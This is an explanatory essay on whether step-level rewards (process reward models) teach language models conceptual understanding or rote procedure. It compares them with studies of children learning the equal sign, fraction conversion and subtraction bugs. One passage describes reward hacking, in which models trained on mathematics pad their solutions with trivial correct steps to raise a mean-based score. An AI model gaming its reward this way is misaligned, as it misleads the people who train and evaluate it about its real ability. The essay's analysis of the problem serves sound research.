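# Do Rewards for Correct Reasoning Steps Teach Language Models Understanding or Rote Procedure?

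## Step-level rewards, and what would count as understanding

Step-level rewards are a way of training language models to solve problems that take several stages of reasoning, most often in mathematics. A model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers. The simplest way to improve it is to reward correct final answers. Step-level rewards instead score each written step, in the hope that a model rewarded for sound steps will learn to reason soundly. Whether the resulting skill carries over to problems unlike those in training is a separate question. Psychologists have long studied a version of this question in children, who can often carry out a method in arithmetic without knowing why it works.

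### How a reward changes what a model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and everything written so far. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a problem x is therefore a product of the probabilities of its tokens:

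π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The reasoning trace consists of the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. The model produces the trace and the answer by the same mechanism. The trace matters because every later token depends on it, so an error in line two becomes part of the input for line three.

Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The model attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a chain of decisions, in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. An outcome reward comes only at the end of that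 chain. In its simplest form, it is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

One widely used algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each problem the policy writes a group of solutions, and the algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight solutions reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely, with limits on how far one update can move the policy. If all eight solutions succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the reward does not influence the update.

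With an outcome reward, every token in a solution gets the same advantage. If a solution has a false third line but a correct answer, the false line gets +1.73 like every other line. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, randomly picked some with correct answers, and had people check the working. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger for harder problems.

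School arithmetic has an example of how this can happen. A pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, and writes 1/4, which is correct. The same pupil simplifies 12/24 by striking out the 2s and again writes 1/4, but the answer is 1/2. Striking out digits works only by coincidence, because it is not division by a common factor. If the numerator has digits "ab" and the denominator "bc", striking out b leaves a/c, which equals the original fraction only when c(9a + b) = 10ab. Apart from trivial cases such as 22/22, exactly four fractions satisfy that condition: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The pupil would get full marks on a test made up of these four, and an outcome reward computed on them would reinforce the faulty rule.

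A step-level reward is meant to catch the bad line itself. A process reward model, or PRM, is a model trained to read a problem and a partial solution and to score the latest step, typically between 0 and 1. The training algorithm can credit each step's tokens with that step's own score, or it can fold the scores into one number for the whole solution. The choice of folding rule has consequences. Take a five-step solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and then let the policy append five trivially true lines that each score 1.0:

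| Rule for combining step scores | Original solution | With five trivial lines appended |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 1.00 |

If a solution's reward is the mean of its step scores, a model can make a bad step count for less by adding correct but unnecessary steps. If the reward is the last step's score, an earlier bad step has no effect unless the PRM also marks down the steps that depend on it. Padding can't raise the minimum score, but if the minimum is the reward, one mistakenly harsh score can give a good solution a low reward. Raising the reward without getting better at the task is called reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on mathematics did this by padding their solutions.

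### Three sources of step labels

A PRM learns to score steps from a set of problems, solutions cut into steps, and a label for each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the labels by how much human work goes into them. Sorting them by the evidence behind each label is more useful for understanding what a PRM ends up measuring. That evidence can be a person's judgement, a known solution, or the results of sampling.

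The most direct way to label steps is to have a person mark each one right or wrong. PRM800K, a public dataset of such marks on competition mathematics, is the usual reference point. The work is slow and expensive, and it needs a convention for steps that come after a mistake, since a step can follow logically from a false one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels only the position of the first wrong step, on the grounds that correctness becomes ambiguous from there on. Developers who cannot afford annotators often have a strong language model judge the steps in the same way, though its labels are less reliable.

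When a problem already has a worked solution, software can compare each generated step with the steps in that solution and credit those that match. SPARE, a method that both surveys cover, labels steps this way. It needs one worked solution per problem instead of an annotator for every attempt. However, if a model takes a different valid route, its steps may match nothing in the known solution and so receive no credit.

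Scoring steps by sampling requires only the correct final answer, not an annotator or a worked solution. A solution is cut off after a given step, and a model completes it k times. If m of the completions reach the correct answer, the step scores m/k. A variant, the hard label, is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does. Zhang and colleagues used k = 8. When the true success rate is one half, the standard error of m/k is then √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18, so two equally good steps can easily receive quite different scores.

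Human and sampled labels both give a step a number between 0 and 1, but a human label records whether the step is valid, while a sampled label records how often one particular model reaches the right answer from that point. The sampled label is therefore a forecast. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning terms to distinguish a PRM, which should judge the current step, from a value model, which estimates future success. They conclude that training a PRM on sampled labels turns it into a value model.

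Scoring a step by how often completions from it succeed can give a false step a high score or a valid step a low one. After the false line "strike out the 6s, leaving 1/4" in simplifying 16/64, the model only has to copy out the answer. Nearly all completions will succeed, and the step may well score 8/8, where a human annotator would give it 0. A solver simplifying 391/529 might instead start by observing that any common factor of the two numbers must also divide their difference, 138. This is true and leads to the answer, 17/23. But if the model completing the solution makes frequent errors in long arithmetic and finishes correctly only once in eight tries, this valid step scores 1/8. A better model would raise the score, though the step would be the same.

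Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often this matters. They computed hard labels by sampling completions from seven different models and compared them with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps. Larger models did not produce better agreement. Completions from a model with 32 billion parameters gave 63 percent, and those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion gave about 66. One reason is that capable models often notice and correct an error in an earlier step, so the wrong step is labelled correct. When Xie and colleagues had another language model find and discount the completions that succeeded by revising the step in question, agreement rose for all seven models, but only to between 67 and 71 percent.

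*MM-PRM* (2025), which deals with problems that include images, keeps the fractional scores rather than treating the mismatch as mere noise, because they also carry information about how hard the problem is and how critical the step is. *GenPRM* (2025) divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it. In the 391/529 example, if a model succeeds once in eight tries from the start and once in eight after the observation about 138, the ratio is 1, so the step is no longer penalised for difficulty it did not cause. This ratio is fairer than the raw score, but it still measures progress towards an answer, and a line that strikes out digits can score well. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) keeps correctness and chance of success as two separate outputs, which at least avoids using one number for both.

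The source of the labels affects what a PRM can do. Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on each kind of judgement and tested them on two tasks. The first was to pick the best of eight solutions, scored by whether the chosen solution's final answer was correct. The PRM trained on their sampled labels averaged 65.9 percent and the one trained on human labels 64.9. That gap is too small to support much of a conclusion, especially since a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better than either (66.2). The second task was to find the first wrong step in a solution, or to say that there was none. The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM could not do well by approving everything. The PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5, the one trained on a language model's judgements 46.5, and the one trained on sampled labels 40.1, although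 the last had more than three times as much training data as the human-labelled one.

The same study found that the best rule for combining step scores depends on how the PRM's training data was labelled. PRMs trained on sampled labels picked better solutions when only the last step's score counted, while those trained on human or machine judgements did better with the product or minimum of all the scores. This is expected, because a PRM trained on sampled labels forecasts whether the solution will succeed, and its last forecast already takes the earlier steps into account. A PRM trained on judgements scores the validity of each step separately, so one low score is enough to mark the whole solution as flawed.

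### Procedural and conceptual knowledge

So far "valid" has described written steps, but understanding would be a property of whoever writes them, and it needs a testable definition. *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of Mathematics* (Rittle-Johnson and Alibali, 1999), a study of how children learn mathematics, defines procedural knowledge as "action sequences for solving problems". It defines conceptual knowledge as an explicit or implicit grasp of the principles that govern a domain and of how pieces of knowledge in that domain relate. A pupil who can divide the top and bottom of 12/24 by 12 has procedural knowledge. A pupil who can also explain why dividing both by the same number leaves the value unchanged, and why striking out digits generally does not, has some conceptual knowledge too. The definition doesn't refer to inner experience, so it applies to a language model as readily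 as to a child.

Rittle-Johnson and Alibali add that conceptual and procedural knowledge lie on a continuum and cannot always be separated. Researchers mostly accept this, so we should doubt any claim that a learner, human or machine, has only one of them. Rittle-Johnson, Schneider and Star (2015), in *Not a One-Way Street*, reviewed the evidence on mathematics learning and concluded that each kind of knowledge supports the other. Practising correct steps could therefore, in principle, lead a learner to the ideas behind them, but whether it does in a given case has to be tested.

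In *Defining and measuring conceptual knowledge in mathematics*, Crooks and Alibali (2014) reviewed 104 sources on three topics in early mathematics and found that only about 35 percent defined conceptual knowledge. The tasks used to measure it often didn't match the definitions. They propose keeping two components: knowledge of general principles, such as that the equal sign means "the same as", and knowledge of the principles underlying procedures, meaning why a method works, what each step is for, and which problems the method suits. Step-level rewards might be expected to teach the second component, if they teach either.

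Solving problems of a practised type is weak evidence of understanding, because a memorised method is enough to solve them. Crooks and Alibali describe a similar problem in research on counting. A child counts a row of objects, an adult asks "how many?", and the child repeats the last number spoken. This is correct, but some children may have learned only that the last number is the right thing to say. Three kinds of test give stronger evidence.

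**Transfer** is success on problems that differ from the practised ones. In near transfer, the problems differ in surface details, such as the numbers in a fraction. In far transfer, they differ in structure or setting, as when someone who practised simplifying 12/24 has to simplify a fraction with letters in it. A procedure learned by rote tends to fail when a problem no longer fits it, while somebody who knows the principle can adapt the method. Transfer is therefore evidence of understanding, but limited evidence, since a sufficiently general procedure will also work on some unfamiliar problems.

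Another approach is to have learners **judge unfamiliar methods** instead of solving problems. The experimenter shows a solution, and the learner says whether the method is acceptable. The informative items are solutions that are correct but unusual. In counting studies, an adult may start in the middle of a row, count every object exactly once, and ask whether that was a proper count. Even fairly young children approve of ordinary correct counts, but they find it harder to judge wrong or unusual ones. A child who rejects the count from the middle has mistaken the usual sequence of actions for the rule. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali used this type of task in their experiment on the equal sign.

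Wrong answers can also show which rule a learner is following, which is the basis of **diagnosing consistent errors**. In the problem 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, the correct answer is 9. A child who adds all the numbers writes 15, one who adds only the numbers before the equal sign writes 12, and one who copies the number just before the equal sign writes 5. A single 12 might be a slip, but a page of such answers points to a misconception, a wrong rule that the learner applies consistently and that gives right answers on some problems. The method depends on choosing problems where the right and wrong rules give different answers. For the pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits, 12/24 is a more useful question than 16/64, because striking out digits gives 1/4 for both, which is correct only for 16/64.

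No single test settles the matter, and Crooks and Alibali recommend using several together and looking at the pattern.

### The grader and the policy

Step-level training involves two models, the PRM that grades the reasoning steps and the policy trained on those grades, and these tests can give different results for each. There is fairly strong evidence that a policy can fail to learn good reasoning even when the PRM recognises it.

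In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score whole responses. Researchers usually judge these models by accuracy, the share of response pairs ranked in the right order, but the paper proves that accuracy is not enough. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, the policy gets almost no training signal. The time needed for any fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes that minimum time ten times longer. Training can therefore be far slower with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly than with an inaccurate one that spreads its scores, and a reward model that suits one policy can fail with another. The proof of that comparison uses a simplified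 policy, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The paper does not study step scores, but training on them also works by raising an expected reward, so PRMs probably have the same problem.

Reinforcement learning with a PRM can have a worse problem than slowness, because it makes the policy produce more of whatever scores well, including steps the PRM wrongly rewards. When a PRM only chooses among finished solutions, the policy doesn't change, so a few misjudged steps do limited harm. This difference may explain why, as Liu and colleagues find, PRMs often beat graders of whole solutions at selecting correct answers but have a much less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. They also cite work in which training with a moderately accurate grader produced a better model than training with a more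 accurate one.

The PRM and the policy therefore need separate tests. The PRM's job is to judge steps, so it should be tested on whether it accepts valid steps that look nothing like its training data and rejects false steps that look familiar. The policy should be tested for transfer on out-of-distribution problems, meaning problems drawn from a different range or kind than its training problems, without the PRM choosing among its attempts. Someone also has to check trace validity, that is, whether every step is correct and follows from what came before, because the policy can still reach a right answer to a new problem through an invalid step like striking out the 6s.

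## A lesson on the equal sign: teaching the procedure or the concept

Schoolchildren see thousands of problems like 3 + 4 = __, in which the equal sign comes just before the answer, and many take the sign to mean "work out the total". This interpretation doesn't work for 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, where the two sides must be made equal, and most American pupils between third and fifth grade get such problems wrong. In 1999, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali used these problems to compare a short lesson on a procedure for filling the blank with one on the principle behind it. A pupil who learns only the procedure somewhat resembles a model trained on correct steps.

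### Two short lessons

The pupils were fourth and fifth graders, ten years old on average. They took a screening test with two problems of the form a + b + c = a + __, and 59 got both wrong. The researchers randomly assigned these 59 to a concept group, a procedure group or a control group that had no lesson.

In the concept group, the experimenter pointed to the equal sign and explained that the amount before it "needs to equal the amount after it," sweeping a hand under each side while mentioning it. The numbers after the sign "need to add up to the same amount" as those before it. The experimenter gave no method or answers.

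The procedure group learned a method called grouping. The experimenter told them that "there is more than one way to solve these problems". For 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, the experimenter then pointed to the 3 on each side and said that "all you need to do is add the 4 and the 5 together". The lesson did not explain why grouping works, which is that taking the same number away from both sides leaves them equal, so if a + b + c = a + x, then x = b + c.

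Both groups heard their lesson twice and tried a new problem after each hearing, without finding out whether their answer was right. They then solved four more problems of the same form. In the procedure group, 14 of 15 pupils used grouping on all four. In the concept group, 14 of 17 worked out at least one correct method for themselves, most often by totalling the left side and finding the number that brings the right side to the same total. The two groups did about equally well on these problems and on two more the next day, so results on the practised form alone would suggest that the lessons worked equally well.

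### Transfer the next day

The second day's test also had ten transfer problems, two of each form below. The numbers in the examples are made up.

| What changed | Example | Answer | Does grouping still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank moved | 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 2 × 3 × 4 = 2 × __ | 12 | Yes, by multiplying |
| Multiplication, blank moved | 2 × 3 × 4 = __ × 4 | 6 | Yes, by multiplying |
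| No repeated number | 3 + 4 + 5 = 6 + __ | 6 | No |
| No repeated number, blank moved | 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 6 | 6 | No |

The concept group solved 5.9 of the ten on average, the control group 2.7 and the procedure group 1.7. Comparing the two taught groups gave F(1, 45) = 9.30, where F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. If the lessons were equally good, an F at least this large would come up by chance about four times in a thousand.

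Grouping works on six of the ten test problems, so a pupil who used it on all six would have scored 6, slightly above the concept group's average. The test may look unfair to the procedure group because grouping can't solve the other four, which have no repeated number, but the group mostly failed to use grouping even where it would have worked. They matched the concept group on multiplication problems with the blank at the end but did worse on the other four forms, including 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5, which differs from the practised problems only in where the blank is.

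A procedure might fail on new problems if a pupil misremembers it. For example, a pupil taught to "add the two numbers that are not repeated" might come to remember the rule as "add the last two numbers before the equal sign". Both rules give 9 on 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __, so practice on problems of this form would never expose the mistake. On 3 + 4 + 5 = 6 + __, the misremembered rule still gives 9, but the correct answer is 6.

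Instead, the procedure group usually went back to the wrong method they had used before the lesson, or switched to another common one. On 3 + 4 + 5 = 6 + __, that means adding everything before the equal sign (12) or adding every number (18). Faulty adaptations of grouping, such as adding the last two numbers regardless of the problem, appeared in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The lesson had replaced the old methods only for problems that looked like the ones in the lesson. Just 2 of the 15 pupils in the procedure group tried a correct method on every transfer problem, compared with 10 of the 17 in the concept group.

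Four pupils in the concept group had come up with grouping, and no other method, on their own. They solved an average of five transfer problems, while the 14 who had learned grouping from the experimenter averaged fewer than two. With only four pupils on one side, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14), but it is some reason to think the choice of method was not the only problem.

The procedure group also scored below the pupils who had no lesson, but this doesn't show that teaching a correct procedure does harm, because the researchers screened only the taught groups for pupils who could already solve such problems. Before the lesson, they gave the 43 pupils assigned to those groups four pretest problems and excluded the 11 who solved the last one. The control group took no pretest, so similar pupils stayed in. Four of its 16 pupils solved all ten transfer problems, nearly the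 same proportion as was excluded from the taught groups, and the other twelve solved an average of 0.25.

Without those four, the control group's average falls to 0.25, and the taught groups together do clearly better (F(1, 45) = 11.90). This comparison is also flawed, because it drops pupils from only one group, and drops them for doing well on the same test being compared. The procedure lesson probably helped a little, and there is no good evidence that it hurt. The comparison between the two lessons doesn't have this flaw, because the researchers applied the same filter to both groups before any teaching began.

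### Judging other pupils' methods

Before and after the lessons, the experimenter showed the pupils six methods that "students at another school" had supposedly used, three correct and three incorrect. The pupils rated each one "very smart" (2 points), "kind of smart" (1) or "not so smart" (0). A pupil's score was the average rating of the correct methods minus the average rating of the incorrect ones, so it could range from −2 to +2. A pupil who rated every method "very smart" would score 0.

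The table gives the average change in each rating from the first day to the second. The bottom two rows follow from the others.

| Method | Concept group | Procedure group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: find the number that makes the totals equal | +0.53 | −0.43 | −0.09 |
| Correct: total the left side, subtract the number on the right | −0.09 | −0.47 | −0.22 |
| Correct: grouping | +0.15 | +1.03 | −0.28 |
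| Incorrect: add all the numbers | −0.79 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| Incorrect: add the numbers before the equal sign | 0.00 | −0.30 | −0.03 |
| Incorrect: copy a number into the blank | −0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| **Change in score, all six methods** | +0.52 | +0.23 | −0.21 |
| **Change in score without grouping** | +0.54 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The procedure group's gain of 0.23 across all six methods came from grouping, the one method they had just learned. With grouping included, both taught groups seem to have become better judges, and the difference between them could be due to chance (F(1, 45) = 1.37). Without it, the procedure group's score fell by 0.26 while the concept group's still rose by 0.54, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1, 45) = 11.94). Although the experimenter had told them that other ways existed, the procedure group now rated the correct subtraction method 0.40 on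 average and the incorrect "add all the numbers" method 0.97.

The fall of 0.26 is not much larger than the control group's 0.17, so it does not show that the procedure lesson made pupils worse at judging methods. The lesson taught them to approve of one more method but did not visibly improve their judgement of the others.

The concept group may also have had a favourite method, since making the totals equal is close to what their lesson described. As a rough check, the scores in the table can be recalculated without that method or grouping. The concept group still gains about 0.23, entirely because they marked incorrect methods down, while the procedure group loses about 0.28. The concept group's advantage is smaller but remains, though the score now includes only one correct method.

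### Whether practice can lead to the concept

The pupils also answered seven direct questions about equality, the equal sign and the structure of equations. The procedure group did gain on these, by an average of 0.67 points compared with 1.18 for the concept group, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Rittle-Johnson and Alibali conclude that teaching a procedure can increase conceptual knowledge. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the significant result (F(1, 45) = 5.57) compares the two taught groups combined with the control group. In the procedure group, 8 of 15 pupils improved, compared with 6 of the 16 who had no lesson.

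Better support comes from studies that follow pupils through more practice. Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali (2001), in *Developing conceptual understanding and procedural skill in mathematics*, had fifth and sixth graders place decimals on a number line. Pupils who began with more conceptual knowledge gained more procedural knowledge, and those who gained more procedural knowledge also improved more on the concepts. This is the iterative account, in which progress in either kind of knowledge helps produce progress in the other. However, the results are correlations, and abler pupils may gain more of both kinds of knowledge.

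In a 2015 review, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues defend the same two-way influence with evidence from several topics. The most useful evidence for thinking about training is an experiment by Canobi (2009), in which children solved packets of arithmetic problems for ten minutes on nine occasions. One group had the problems in an order that brought out principles of arithmetic, another had the same problems in random order, and a third did something non-mathematical. The ordered practice improved both procedural and conceptual knowledge, while the random practice produced modest procedural gains and no conceptual ones. Nobody taught either practice group a concept, so practice alone can apparently lead to conceptual knowledge, but whether it did so here depended on the order of the problems.

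Matthews and Rittle-Johnson's *In pursuit of knowledge* (2009) tested procedure teaching under much more favorable conditions than the 1999 lesson did. The study included 40 children from second to fifth grade. Each child saw five examples and then did six practice problems, with feedback on every answer and prompts to explain why answers were right or wrong. The procedure group learned to add the numbers on the left side and subtract the number on the right, which works even when no number appears on both sides. For 3 + 4 + 5 = 6 + __, they would calculate 12 − 6 = 6.

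This time the procedure group did about as well as the concept group on transfer problems (F(1, 35) = 0.91) but still scored clearly lower on conceptual knowledge (F(1, 35) = 16.44). So two groups can transfer equally well and still differ in what they know about the principle, at least when the procedure is general enough and the practice good enough. Matthews and Rittle-Johnson made all the improvements together, so we can't tell which of them closed the gap. The more general procedure can't be the whole explanation, because Perry (1991) had taught the same subtraction method in a brief lesson and found poor transfer.

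Perry also tried teaching the concept and the procedure together. Those pupils transferred no better than pupils who learned only the procedure, and worse than those who learned only the concept. Rittle-Johnson, Fyfe and Loehr (2015), in *Just tell me how to solve it*, studied this question again in a randomised experiment with 180 second graders in 13 classrooms. Half the children had a lesson on the meaning of the equal sign twice. The other half had it once, followed by a step-by-step procedure, so that both groups were taught for the same amount of time.

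The two groups did not reliably differ right after the lesson. Three weeks later, the concept-only children were ahead by 0.32 standard deviations on conceptual knowledge (p = 0.01) and 0.26 on procedural knowledge (p = 0.04). These effects are modest. A gap of 0.26 puts the average concept-only child ahead of roughly 60 percent of the other group. It made no difference whether children tried the problems before or after the lesson. The journal version, *Improving conceptual and procedural knowledge* (2016), concludes that within a single lesson, extra time on the concept may be worth more than time on a procedure. This is a narrower claim than saying that the procedure interfered with learning. The concept-only children also heard the explanation twice, and the repetition may be why they remembered more.

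This evidence doesn't settle the best order for teaching concepts and procedures. The 2015 review found no study that compared teaching concepts first with teaching procedures first. It did find a study in which sixth graders took six computer lessons on decimals, with either all the concept lessons first or concept and procedure lessons alternating. Alternating the lessons led to equal conceptual knowledge and better procedural knowledge, as the iterative account would predict.

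### Is procedural knowledge necessarily shallow?

In *Reconceptualizing Procedural Knowledge* (2005), Star argued that the usual contrast between conceptual and procedural knowledge was biased, because researchers in mathematics education tended to treat conceptual knowledge as deep and procedural knowledge as superficial. Star and Stylianides (2013), in *Procedural and Conceptual Knowledge*, restate the argument by separating the type of knowledge, which is what someone knows (a principle or a method), from its quality, which is how well they know it. A pupil who can recite a definition of the equal sign but can't do anything with it has superficial conceptual knowledge. Star calls it deep procedural knowledge when someone knows several methods, sees at once which one suits a problem, and notices when a method doesn't apply.

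The procedure group in the 1999 study learned only one method and was never told explicitly when it stops working. Their low transfer scores therefore count only against this limited kind of procedure teaching. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali largely accept this, listing among their study's limits that teaching several procedures, or one procedure with its justification, might have worked better. They also point out that their concept lesson stuck closely to the test problems, and that these problems are simple enough for a ten-year-old to invent a method. Knowing the principle might not be enough to work out a long algorithm.

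How far apart the two sides are depends on whether deep procedural knowledge requires conceptual knowledge. *An alternative reconceptualization of procedural and conceptual knowledge* (2007), a reply to Star, offers a definition that combines Star's proposal with older ones. In *A Rejoinder Foregrounding Procedural Knowledge* (2007), Star maintains that pupils can know procedures flexibly and critically without drawing on links to concepts. The dispute is partly about labels. Crooks and Alibali count knowing why a method works and which problems it suits as conceptual knowledge, but Star would call much of this deep procedural knowledge. Whether a learner can become flexible through wide experience with methods alone is a factual question, and we can't answer it from the brief lessons of 1999.

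### Doubts about the measurements

Even with agreed definitions, one answer can come from either kind of knowledge. Star and Stylianides discuss a task based on the fact that adding the numerators together and the denominators together of two unequal positive fractions always gives a fraction between them. For example, 1/2 and 2/3 give 3/5. A trainee teacher looks at a pupil's use of this trick and then states the general rule. The trainee may have worked out the rule from the pupil's examples or remembered it from a course, and the written answer would be the same.

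Schneider and Stern (2010), in *The Developmental Relations Between Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, tested how serious this problem is. They gave 84 fifth graders in Berlin four common measures of conceptual knowledge and four of procedural knowledge, before and after a lesson on decimals. One group heard an explanation of decimals and compared different ways of writing numbers. A second group memorised where five decimals lie on a number line and then practised placing others. The control group instead corrected and completed a text about elephants. If the measures were sound, the first lesson should have raised all four conceptual scores and the second should have raised all four procedural scores.

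Only two of the eight measures changed as predicted. Written explanations improved most after the concept lesson, and accuracy in placing numbers improved most after the practice. Judging other people's methods, the kind of test Rittle-Johnson and Alibali had used, did not distinguish the groups. Scores on it rose by 8.1 percentage points after the concept lesson, 12.5 after the practice and 10.6 after the elephants. Schneider and Stern acknowledge that their lessons may have been too weak to change some of the measures. Still, a researcher who had picked a different pair of measures would have drawn a different conclusion about the same children.

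The main result of 1999 holds despite this criticism because it is a count of solved problems, and the concept group solved more of them, whatever we call the knowledge they used. It is less certain that they did so because they had more conceptual knowledge. Pupils' scores on the direct questions and the judging test were only moderately correlated at the start (0.37), so the two tests were not measuring quite the same thing.

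Purely mechanical working on a routine problem is also poor evidence that a person lacks the concept. In *Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Metacognition in Routine and Nonroutine Problem Solving*, Braithwaite and Sprague asked university students to think aloud during fraction and decimal arithmetic, in two studies with 64 and 138 participants. Students who brought in concepts while calculating were not significantly more accurate. They expressed more doubt, and doubt was associated with wrong answers. A likely reason is that people who are sure of a procedure just carry it out, and turn to the concept when they get stuck.

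### From pupils to models

The way of testing carries over best to language models. Scores on the practised form did not show a difference of more than four problems in ten that appeared on the transfer test, and scores on the judging test looked good until the researchers took out the taught method. A PRM's average score could hide the same weakness if most of the solutions used to evaluate it follow familiar methods, so its accuracy on solutions with unfamiliar methods needs to be measured separately.

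Unfamiliar problems are harder to find for a language model than for a child. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues stress in their 2015 review that a task measures conceptual knowledge only if the learner has no ready procedure for it. The 1999 researchers could be fairly confident that their pupils had no such procedure, since they had watched the pupils fail. A language model has probably seen equations with the blank in every position and tricks like the one with the fractions, so a problem that looks new to the experimenter may be routine for the model.

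The size of the 1999 effect should not carry over to language models. It comes from 32 taught children and lessons that lasted minutes, whereas reinforcement learning can involve many thousands of attempts. The teaching also differed. The experimenter told the procedure group what to do and gave no feedback on their attempts during the lesson. A step-level reward gives feedback on every step but explains nothing, and the policy has to produce a good step by itself before the reward can make that step more likely. The practice with feedback in the study by Matthews and Rittle-Johnson is a closer match, and there the procedure group transferred what it had learned as well as the concept group did. But those children had first heard an explanation of the method, and they received feedback on answers rather than steps.

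Canobi's result suggests paying attention to which problems the policy practises on. Suppose every training problem has the form 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ and the policy writes "4 + 5 = 9, so the blank is 9". The step is correct, so any competent grader will reward it, whether the policy has learned to cancel the repeated number or to add the last two numbers before the equal sign. A more accurate PRM would not help, because the step contains no error. Adding problems like 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 to the training set would help, because there the two rules lead to different steps. Cancelling the repeated 5 leaves 3 + 4 = 7, which is right, while adding the last two numbers gives 9.

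## Pupils and models that apply wrong rules consistently

A pupil can keep a wrong rule through years of marked exercises. The best-known case is Benny, a twelve-year-old whom Erlwanger interviewed for *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973). Since second grade, Benny had learned mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone at their own pace and had to score at least 80 percent on a test before moving on. He was progressing faster than most of his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

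### Benny's rules

To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then put in a decimal point. For 2/10 he got 2 + 10 = 12 and wrote 1.2, when the correct answer is 0.2. He wrote 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4. He knew that his method gave many different fractions the same decimal and saw nothing wrong with that.

To add or multiply decimals, one pupil treated the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem, and put that many in his answer. This is correct for multiplication, where .7 × .5 becomes 35 with two decimal places, or .35. But for .3 + .4 he got .07 instead of .7. He would have scored full marks on a test that contained only multiplication.

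The fraction rule is almost never right, so it's harder to see how it survived the tests. Erlwanger's explanation starts with the answer key, which listed one answer per problem. If Benny wrote 2/4 and the key had 1/2, an aide marked him wrong, although he knew that the two were equal. He concluded that when his answer differed from the key, it was usually the right one in another form. When he failed a test, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase". The exercises made patterns easy to find. In one, pupils had to write mixed numbers as decimals, and they could do it by copying the digits as in the model, 6 24/100 = 6.24. The aide returned the marked work to Benny, and his teacher saw his problems only if he raised them.

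Erlwanger blames IPI for rewarding correct answers however pupils reached them. One case can't show how common this was, or that Benny would have done better in an ordinary class, but it does show how long a wrong rule can last. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and gave Benny remedial lessons. Five weeks later, Benny correctly converted 29/10 to 2.9 but said 4/11 couldn't be converted, because "you can only work with 10". He also still thought that .3 + .4 was .07.

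### Bugs in subtraction

Benny's methods were regular enough to write down as formulas. Brown and Burton (1978) did this systematically for subtraction in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, using a computer program to look for the procedure behind a pupil's wrong answers. They called these procedures bugs, and most were small changes to the correct method.

A common example is "smaller from larger", in which a pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. Another is "borrow from zero", in which a pupil borrows correctly from most digits, but when the digit to borrow from is 0, changes it to 9 without borrowing from the column to its left.

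| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrow from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 53 − 28 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 207 − 128 | 79 | 121 | 179 |

Pupils also make slips, which are unintended and follow no rule. To distinguish slips from bugs, which are wrong rules applied consistently, *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) attributed a bug to a pupil only if the bug reproduced all the pupil's answers on a test, down to the wrong digits. Few studies of language models apply a standard this demanding.

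Brown and VanLehn also tried to explain where bugs come from. In their theory, a pupil has an incomplete procedure, perhaps because nobody has taught the missing part yet. On some problems the procedure reaches an impasse, a step that the pupil believes is impossible. The pupil then improvises a repair and carries on. For example, a pupil who doesn't know how to borrow can't take 8 from 3 in the units column of 53 − 28. One pupil might swap the digits and write 5, which is the smaller-from-larger bug. Another might reason that if you have three apples and someone takes eight, you have none left, and so write 0 and get a final answer of 30. A third might give up on the problem.

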